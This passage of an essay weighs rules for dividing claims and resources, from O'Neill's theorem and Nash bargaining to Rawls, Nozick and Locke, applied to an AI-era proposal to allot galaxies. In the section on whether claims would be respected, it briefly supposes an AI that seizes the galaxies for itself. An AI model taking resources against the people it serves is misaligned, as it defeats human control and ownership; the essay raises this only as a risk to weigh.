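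2. Equal claims get equal awards. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same claim, and let everyone else merge. In one case, Ben joins the others and Ann splits her claim in half, registering one half in Ben's name. In the other case, Ann joins the others and Ben registers half of his claim in Ann's name. Both cases produce the same list of claims, so the two halves together get the same award. Since merging and splitting changed nothing, Ann and Ben must have had equal awards to begin with.
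3. Now cut all the claims into equal units. A's claim is one unit of 100 and B's is three. By step 2, each unit gets a quarter of the 200 available, so A gets 50 and B gets 150.
4. Some claims have no common unit, for instance if one is √2 times the other. A larger claim never gets a smaller award, so such a claim's award lies between those of slightly smaller and slightly larger claims that do fit the units. Making the units smaller closes the gap.

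Step 2 depends on parties being able to register claims under any name. de Frutos illustrates this with a rule that gives everything to the claimant with the lowest number. Creditor 3 could get around this rule by registering part of its claim as creditor 1.

The theorem assumes that awards are never negative and add up to the amount available, and that the rule covers every possible set of claims and any number of claimants. O'Neill's original version had further conditions, which later work removed, including equal treatment of equal claims and a degree of continuity, meaning that small changes in the claims don't make the awards jump. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) shows that it is enough to rule out gains from merging or splitting between two parties, as long as there are at least three potential claimants. This result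 covers surpluses as well as losses. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja et al., 2022) needs to rule out such gains only for identical parties, provided that all claims are positive rational numbers.

The case against equal division depends largely on letting the number of parties change. Suppose there are always four parties, who can only transfer claims among themselves. If a 400-unit surplus is divided equally, each party gets 100 units whatever claims are transferred, so no group can gain by transferring claims among its members. *Equal or proportional division of a surplus, and other methods* (1987), an earlier paper by Moulin, derives both equal and proportional sharing using four axioms, one of which rules out gains from such transfers. To exclude equal sharing, Ju and colleagues also require that a party with no claim gets nothing.

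So the theorem supports constant shares only for someone who already thinks the number of parties should not matter. Aumann and Maschler write that the reasoning behind proportional division "looks at dollars rather than people".

### A similar step in Taylor's proof

De Frutos's paper and Taylor's post share an important step, though neither mentions the other's subject. In Taylor's proof, a majority coalition splits into copies of its rival, and symmetry gives every copy the same expected payoff. In the claims problem, B splits into three parties the size of A, and equal treatment gives each the same award.

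The results differ depending on how finely a party can split. Taylor's majority can form only whole copies of its rival, so the theorem guarantees 65% of the players just half of the payoff. If we instead cut claims of 65 and 35 into units of 5, one party has 13 units and the other has 7, so the larger party gets exactly 65%.

In the claims problem, the rival can be divided into smaller parties because, under the axiom, acting together brings no advantage. In Taylor's games, acting together may bring an advantage, as it did for the pair in Armstrong's red-and-blue game. De Frutos thus excludes by assumption the advantage that keeps Taylor's guarantee from being exact. That assumption is reasonable for someone designing a rule, because they can refuse to reward coordination, but a party facing a real rival can't assume that coordination brings no advantage.

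### Who can actually regroup

In practice, claimants can often merge or split their claims. A bank can transfer part of its claim to subsidiaries, and business partners can appear as one creditor or several. If nobody can check who is behind each claim, any rule other than the proportional one gives parties a reason to reorganise. Moulin therefore finds proportional division compelling when claims resemble anonymous bonds.

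People are different because they can form alliances but can't split into two people. De Frutos makes a similar point about income tax, where a married couple may be able to file jointly but a single taxpayer can't file as two. When claimants can merge but not split, a rule only needs to make merging unprofitable. Among continuous rules that treat equal claims equally and apply the same principle within every subgroup, those that meet this requirement range from equal awards to proportional division, and they never give a larger claim more per unit than a smaller one. If claimants can only split, the acceptable rules range from proportional division to equal losses.

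The argument for constant shares is therefore much weaker when the parties are people. A company can give shareholders one vote per share, so that nobody gains votes by dividing their shares among relatives. A country that gives each citizen one vote doesn't need that protection, as long as it can tell citizens apart. Many cases fall between these two. Ju (2004), in *Coalitional Manipulation on Communication Network*, studies what happens when only parties connected through a network can regroup.

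Proportional division is also vulnerable to exaggeration. If A convinces everyone that it held 200 units before the disaster instead of 100, its proportional award rises from 50 to 80. Under equal awards, it gets 100 either way. Moulin notes that equal awards are the only equitable method that gives nobody a reason to misreport a claim. Real holdings may be harder to fake than claims, but parties that expect a proportional division on a known future date have a reason to acquire as much as they can beforehand.

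### Bargaining from what happens without a deal

So far, the parties' claims have determined their awards. Bargaining theory starts instead from the *disagreement point*, what each party would get if they failed to agree, and measures gains from there. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains:

*(u − d) × (v − e)*

Here *u* and *v* are the values the two parties place on the agreement, and *d* and *e* are the values they place on disagreement. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975, in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without making the other worse off than under disagreement.

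Suppose A has 100 units and B has 300, and a deal would raise their combined total to 800. If each party values every unit equally, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both split the 400-unit surplus evenly, leaving A with 300 and B with 500. If the value of A's gain instead rises with the square root of the units gained, A gets about 133 of the extra units under Nash's solution and 153 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Neither solution is designed to keep shares constant.

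The disagreement point can also differ greatly from current holdings. In the earlier race for a second galaxy, one side started with 0.9 of a galaxy and the other with 0.1, and racing left them with about 1.37 and 0.32. If they bargain knowing that they will race if talks fail, and value galaxies in proportion to their size, both solutions give them about 1.53 and 0.47. The large side gets more than it would from racing, but its share drops from 90% to 76%. The small side would get another 0.1 if it could also credibly threaten to destroy a further 0.2 of a galaxy belonging to its rival should talks fail.

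These solutions are awkward for people who are waiting to decide what they want. To calculate their gains, they need to know how much they would value additional resources, which is one of the things they haven't decided. Rules based on claims need only a record of what everyone held.

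## Moral arguments about whose share to preserve, and from what date

A record of what everyone held is easy to apply, but someone still has to justify using it. People who want to preserve shares usually answer that they want to leave the recorded distribution in place only until everybody has had time to think, and that doing so doesn't endorse it.

### The case for neutrality

Suppose two groups hold 60% and 40% of all resources, and each thinks the other would ruin the future. If they agree to keep their shares, neither has to persuade the other or admit that it might be wrong. Later, each can use its share for whatever it then thinks best.

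Such an agreement works as a truce. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, which announced a proposal for managing advanced AI, compared it to the settlement of religious wars. Each side thought the other's victory would be horrible, yet agreeing to tolerate each other has turned out better than most other deals people have tried. The obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over values, and the winner may not have the best ones.

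Another participant preferred *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which AI works out what people would want after idealised reflection and acts on that. The first participant agreed that the idea deserved more attention, but wanted a plan that a fairly smart reader would find reasonable after one paragraph. They didn't have such a paragraph for extrapolated volition, which is much harder to explain than "everyone keeps their share".

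Parties can also agree to a truce without accepting that each deserves what it holds. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by 1959, and three of the claims overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty of that year neither recognised nor rejected any of them, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. Similarly, a judge can order two companies to leave a disputed asset alone until the trial without deciding who owns it.

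This is a good argument for a temporary freeze, because the judge does eventually hold the trial, but a much weaker one for a permanent division.

Even a truce can't be neutral on everything. A commenter asked what would stop religious believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful for ever. Among billions of people, someone would do it, and others might follow to prove their own loyalty. They would keep their share of influence, but it would no longer be flexible. The defender of the truce expected few people to do this and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. That may be a sensible rule, but it favours people who want to keep thinking over people who think they have already found the truth.

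### Choosing the date

Courts in the United States often define the status quo as the last uncontested state of affairs before the dispute. Otherwise a party could seize something and then ask the judge to preserve the situation. There was no date when the distribution of the world's wealth was uncontested, and the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of shares of world output show how much the choice of date matters.

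| Year | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 33% | 16% | 2% |
| 1950 | 5% | 4% | 27% |

Freezing shares in 1820 would have given China more than fifteen times the American share, while freezing them in 1950 would have given the United States more than five times China's. Invention and investment explain part of the change, but so do conquest and colonial rule. Preserving the 1950 shares would treat all of these causes alike.

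The choice could matter even more during very fast growth. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander assumes that the American and Chinese economies start out equal and calculates that if American output grew by 150% a year and Chinese output by 100%, the American economy would be nine times the size of China's after ten years. A freeze at the start would give China half of the two countries' combined output, and a freeze ten years later would give it less than a tenth.

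If the date is still in the future, and people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when AI replaces human labour, they have reason to take reckless bets and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. A past date avoids this problem, but the parties have to agree on old records, and each will favour the year when it did best.

Refusing to choose a date doesn't help either. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarises an argument that equally good AI investment advice could give everyone the same return. Each person's share of wealth would then stay fixed from that point, even though nobody had chosen the date.

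An expiry date would make a bad baseline less harmful. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Those who are ahead would still benefit while the arrangement lasted, and they might use that time to make it permanent.

### Threats and free exchange

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. His example came from R. B. Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide the evenings between a trumpeter and a pianist who can hear each other play. The trumpeter would rather have both play at once than neither, while the pianist would rather have silence. Braithwaite's solution gave the trumpeter about 60% of the evenings, because he would be hurt less if the agreement broke down.

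In Dai's button game, too, the player who minds destruction less wins everything. Rawls wanted principles of justice to rank people's claims by something other than their power to intimidate. If present holdings partly reflect past threats, preserving them continues to reward those threats.

Defenders can reply that a truce was never meant to be a theory of justice. Rawls raised a second worry in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He called an agreement that rests on a balance of power a *modus vivendi*, and he thought the parties would keep it only as long as they had nothing to gain by breaking it. Preserving shares only partly addresses this worry, because in Hirshleifer's difference form of contest, the truce could break down as both sides grew, even if their shares stayed the same.

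Robert Nozick made another argument against fixed shares in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks the reader to start from whatever distribution they think is just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The shares have changed, but everyone who paid did so willingly. Keeping the original distribution would require forbidding such payments or repeatedly taking the money back.

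One response is to protect shares only against losses that people didn't agree to. That rule allows the basketball game, but it also allows the outcome Trammell and Patel forecast, in which patient investors end up with nearly everything because other people chose to spend. "Preserving shares" therefore means either permanent limits on what people may do with their resources, or little more than a ban on theft and fraud, which lets shares change by any amount.

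G. A. Cohen objected in 1977 that Nozick had left out third parties. Children who never bought a ticket will grow up in a society where Chamberlain is very rich, and his wealth may give him power over them. Nozick's theory doesn't support freezing present holdings either, because it requires people to have acquired them justly and calls for the correction of past injustice.

### How much is enough for others?

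John Locke wrote in 1689 that people could come to own part of nature by working on it, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. This condition concerns the amount left for others. Someone who drinks from a river increases their share of the water, but nobody else has reason to care, because they still have the whole river.

When the stock is fixed and everyone wants as much of it as possible, Locke's rule turns into equal shares per person, which would be very different from shares in proportion to wealth. Nozick noticed that the first person to find nothing left can complain about the person before, who took the last of it. That person can complain about the one before, and so on back to the first taker. By Ord's figure of 20 billion galaxies, an equal share for about 8 billion people would be 2.5 galaxies each. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number that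 civilisations could colonise at about 4 billion, which would leave half a galaxy each.

Nozick preferred a weaker version of Locke's proviso, under which claiming a resource must not leave anyone worse off than if it had stayed unowned. Almost any division of the galaxies would meet that condition, since most people would never have reached one on their own.

International law is closer to Locke's starting point than to any division by wealth. According to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026), international law has long defined celestial objects as "the province of all mankind". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim them as territory. Nobody holds a share of the distant galaxies today, so there is no share to preserve. Dividing them in proportion to wealth would extend an existing division of the Earth to somewhere it has never applied.

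Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether people have enough, however much others have. Suppose ten people each need five units of something to survive, and there are 40 units. If they share equally, each gets four and everyone dies, but eight could live if the other two got nothing. Preserving equal shares is therefore the worst possible policy in this case. But Frankfurt's view is hard to apply to people who haven't decided what they want, because they can't yet say how much would be enough.

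Derek Parfit's priority view holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, in absolute terms. He compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

Parfit also gave the best-known argument against caring about relative position for its own sake, the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that makes the rich as poor as everyone else is an improvement in one respect, though it helps nobody. Blinding the sighted where some people are blind would also be an improvement in one respect.

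Preserving shares can have an even stranger result than egalitarian leveling down, which at least produces equality. In the first section's example, humans and the AI hold 500 units each in future A, while in future B humans hold 49.5 and the AI holds 0.5. Someone who insists on a 99% share for humans picks B, where both sides have far less and the division is much less equal.

### Domination

The objection doesn't apply to people who value a share for the protection it gives them. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), counts a person as dominated when someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, even if the master provides a larger food ration.

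AI could make this problem worse. According to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, AI that replaces labour will weaken society's incentives to care about people, while making those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. Workers today can refuse to work, but people who live on a government payment have nothing comparable to withhold, so the government could halve the payment without losing anything it needs.

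Zvi Mowshowitz mostly favours absolute resources over relative share. He would happily live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and neither he nor his loved ones aged or died. But he thinks it is a good counterargument that great wealth tends to turn into power, and that people are often right to distrust inequality for that reason.

The concern about domination supports limiting the largest holdings better than it supports preserving everyone's existing share. Someone who has a thousandth of a percent of the world's wealth and is at another person's mercy will still be at their mercy if that share never changes. Votes, independent courts and a right to leave might protect that person better than a little extra wealth would. A group that holds 99% has reason to keep a secure majority so that others can't dominate it, but it may be able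 to give up a few percentage points and still have one.

### A moon of one's own

All of these arguments came up in 2026 in a dispute about who should own space. The dispute began with a fear in Silicon Valley of a "permanent underclass" of everyone who wasn't rich before AI took over all work. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander told well-off readers to stop worrying, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. He argued that even if a few oligarchs captured the future, the worst case for these readers would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

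The joke annoyed many readers, and Alexander restated his case more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 invested in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People without savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistributed 1% of all wealth. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. In the United States, charity now redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%.

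Alexander's argument concerns only absolute wealth. After hundredfold growth, a person can lose 99% of their share and still be as rich as before. He grants that people whose jobs disappear early may suffer badly before the growth arrives. He also regards rule by a tiny number of people as a serious danger, but one that has more to do with democracy and freedom than with personal poverty.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives only in 2040. Plan A is a recommendation, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that its authors see a 5–20% chance of something like it happening. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander, who wrote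 some of the text, says the team moved the auction of galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it might put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, everyone gets claims on space and may sell them. The supplement considers a waiting period before sales. Because rich people can buy claims with assets on Earth, the final division partly reflects wealth from before AI. This resembles Nozick's basketball example, in which fans' voluntary payments to a star player change the initial distribution of wealth.

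Whether the rich could buy out more than a small minority of people depends on the price. One commenter doubted it, because there might not be enough money on Earth. The world's assets are worth very roughly $500 trillion. If all 20 billion galaxies together were worth the same, each person's 2.5 galaxies would cost $62,500, and buying out half of humanity would take half of the world's assets. At a hundredth of that price, or $625 per person, buying out everyone would take $5 trillion. Many people in poor countries might accept $625 for something they never expected to visit. A later government could call a sale on those terms unfair and reverse it.

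### Lifespans

Critics of the epilogue reply that galaxies aren't luxury goods. Living and thinking use up a finite supply of *negentropy*, the capacity of matter and energy to do useful work. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much as one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay imagined people who live for 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion because a few owners have taken 99% of everything. The commenter compared this to the rich taking all the timber and leaving the poor to freeze in winter.

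Alexander's moon looks much less generous on this view. It would support a person for an extremely long time, but our own moon has less than a billionth of a billionth of the Milky Way's ordinary matter.

The lifespan argument is also about absolute amounts. People die sooner because they run out of resources, and a neighbour's galaxy matters only because they could have used it themselves. The levelling-down objection therefore doesn't apply, because destroying the neighbour's galaxy wouldn't help anyone live longer. The argument assumes that later years are worth about as much as earlier ones, so someone who thinks a second trillion years would add little to the first has less reason to complain.

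One proposed remedy is to ban the sale of claims, including indirect sales such as thousand-year leases. The law already bars people from selling their organs or themselves, and American law bars them from signing away Social Security benefits. Russia's privatization vouchers are a warning of what may happen without a ban. But a ban would also block trades that both sides want. For example, a person who doesn't care about space would be left with a galaxy they couldn't exchange for anything on Earth.

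Another remedy is to allot space gradually. One version would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to some later civic process or competition. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so the first round would allot only a small part of one galaxy. The supplement mentions a faster schedule, with 10% of resources allotted now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

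Gradual allotment suits people who want to decide later, and each round can correct mistakes made in the one before. But the winners of early rounds could use what they got to improve their chances in later ones. Someone would also have to guard the unallotted territory.

### Whether anyone would respect the claims

Some people think the dispute is moot because nobody will honour the property claims it concerns. Property rights depend on someone with enough power to enforce them. The Aztecs, for example, had a great deal of gold and lost it to the Spanish. An AI that could take the galaxies for itself would have no obvious reason to hand them to shareholders, and an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve the wealth distribution of one particular decade.

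Less dramatically, AI systems might do roughly what companies and governments tell them, and those institutions might keep property rights because they benefit from them. AI systems might also want secure property for themselves. That wouldn't guarantee humans anything, since powerful groups have often respected one another's property while taking everyone else's.

Distance makes enforcement harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so the threat of later punishment would deter very little. The paper proposes sending superintelligent surveillance with the settlers. Its title refers to Nozick's "nightwatchman state", whose only role is to protect people and their contracts.

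Legal title to a galaxy is a poor measure of influence until someone has built the means to enforce it. Whoever controls those means may have more influence than any owner.

### Counting people who can copy themselves

Equal claims per person and claims in proportion to wealth differ more if people can multiply quickly. Suppose 100 people hold one unit of wealth each, and one of them makes 900 copies of herself. If the copies count as people and bring no new wealth, she and her copies would have about 90% of the claims under an equal division per person, but 1% under a division in proportion to wealth.

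| Method of division | The copier and her copies | The other 99 people |
|---|---|---|
| By wealth | 1% | 99% |
| By head | 90.1% | 9.9% |

The argument that merging and splitting shouldn't be rewarded was weak for people because they can't split in two, but a mind that runs on a computer could. Division by head would then reward whoever copied fastest, while division by wealth would not. But division by wealth leaves each of the 901 with about a thousandth of a unit, even if each copy is as much a person as anyone else. A society can't allow unlimited copying, give every person an equal claim and also protect the shares of people who don't copy.

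One response is to treat all the copies of a person as a single claimant. That works well at first, but a century later the copies may disagree about everything, and they will need their own rule for dividing the claim. Raising loyal children has the same effect as copying, but more slowly. A group that grows by 2% a year becomes about a thousand times as large in 350 years. Forcing children to adopt their parents' values might violate their rights, but many children adopt those values without being forced.

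Counting AI systems would change the totals much sooner. 80,000 Hours says that in Plan A, the population of expert-level AIs doubles once or twice a year. If it started at one billion and doubled yearly, humans would be less than 1% of all minds after ten years, though they might still own everything. Mowshowitz sees little sense in giving every human mind a right to roughly equal wealth while denying that right to more capable AI minds.

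A baseline from before these minds existed gives them no share. It also gives none to humans born later, who get only what others choose to leave them. This is probably the hardest feature of share preservation to defend as neutral, because the parties to the truce are dividing the future among themselves, and most of the people who will live in it had no holdings on the chosen date.

### Is 99% good enough?

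Someone who values the future in proportion to the resources they control can easily accept losing 1% of those resources. The loss comes to 200 million galaxies by Ord's figures, but the alternatives may be far riskier. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and such a person would value a guaranteed 99% of the resources more than an 85% chance of all of them.

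Humans could also hold 99% of resources while a few people owned nearly all of it, so anyone who wants to preserve their own share of influence, or that of their values, has to track it separately from humanity's share.

The value of controlling 99% of the universe also depends on how the remaining 1% is used. Suppose a group gains one point for each percent it controls and loses *k* points for each percent someone else controls, where *k* depends on how bad the group thinks the other party's use is. With 99% of the universe, the group scores 99 − *k*. If the other party makes paperclips that the group considers harmless, *k* is zero and the score is 99. If the other party fills its 1% with suffering, and the group thinks this is 99 times as bad as its own use of the same space would be good, the score is zero.

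The group might do better by giving up some of its share. If it could trade ten more points for an enforceable ban on the terrible use, it would score 89, which is higher than 99 − *k* whenever *k* is more than 10.

Plan A includes bans of this kind, on slavery and torture. Its supplement concedes that advanced AI might have to reflect for some time to work out exactly what the bans cover, including which experiences count as negative. One commenter thought the bans were nowhere near sufficient, because even a galaxy without torture could waste most of its potential. One of the plan's authors expected sufficiently capable AI to solve such problems, but admitted that making AI that good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

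With a ban, the parties also lose some of the neutrality that made the truce attractive, because they have to agree on what is terrible before they have finished thinking about what is good. But a group that doesn't yet know its own *k* still has a reason to seek a ban early, while its 99% gives it the power to insist on one.
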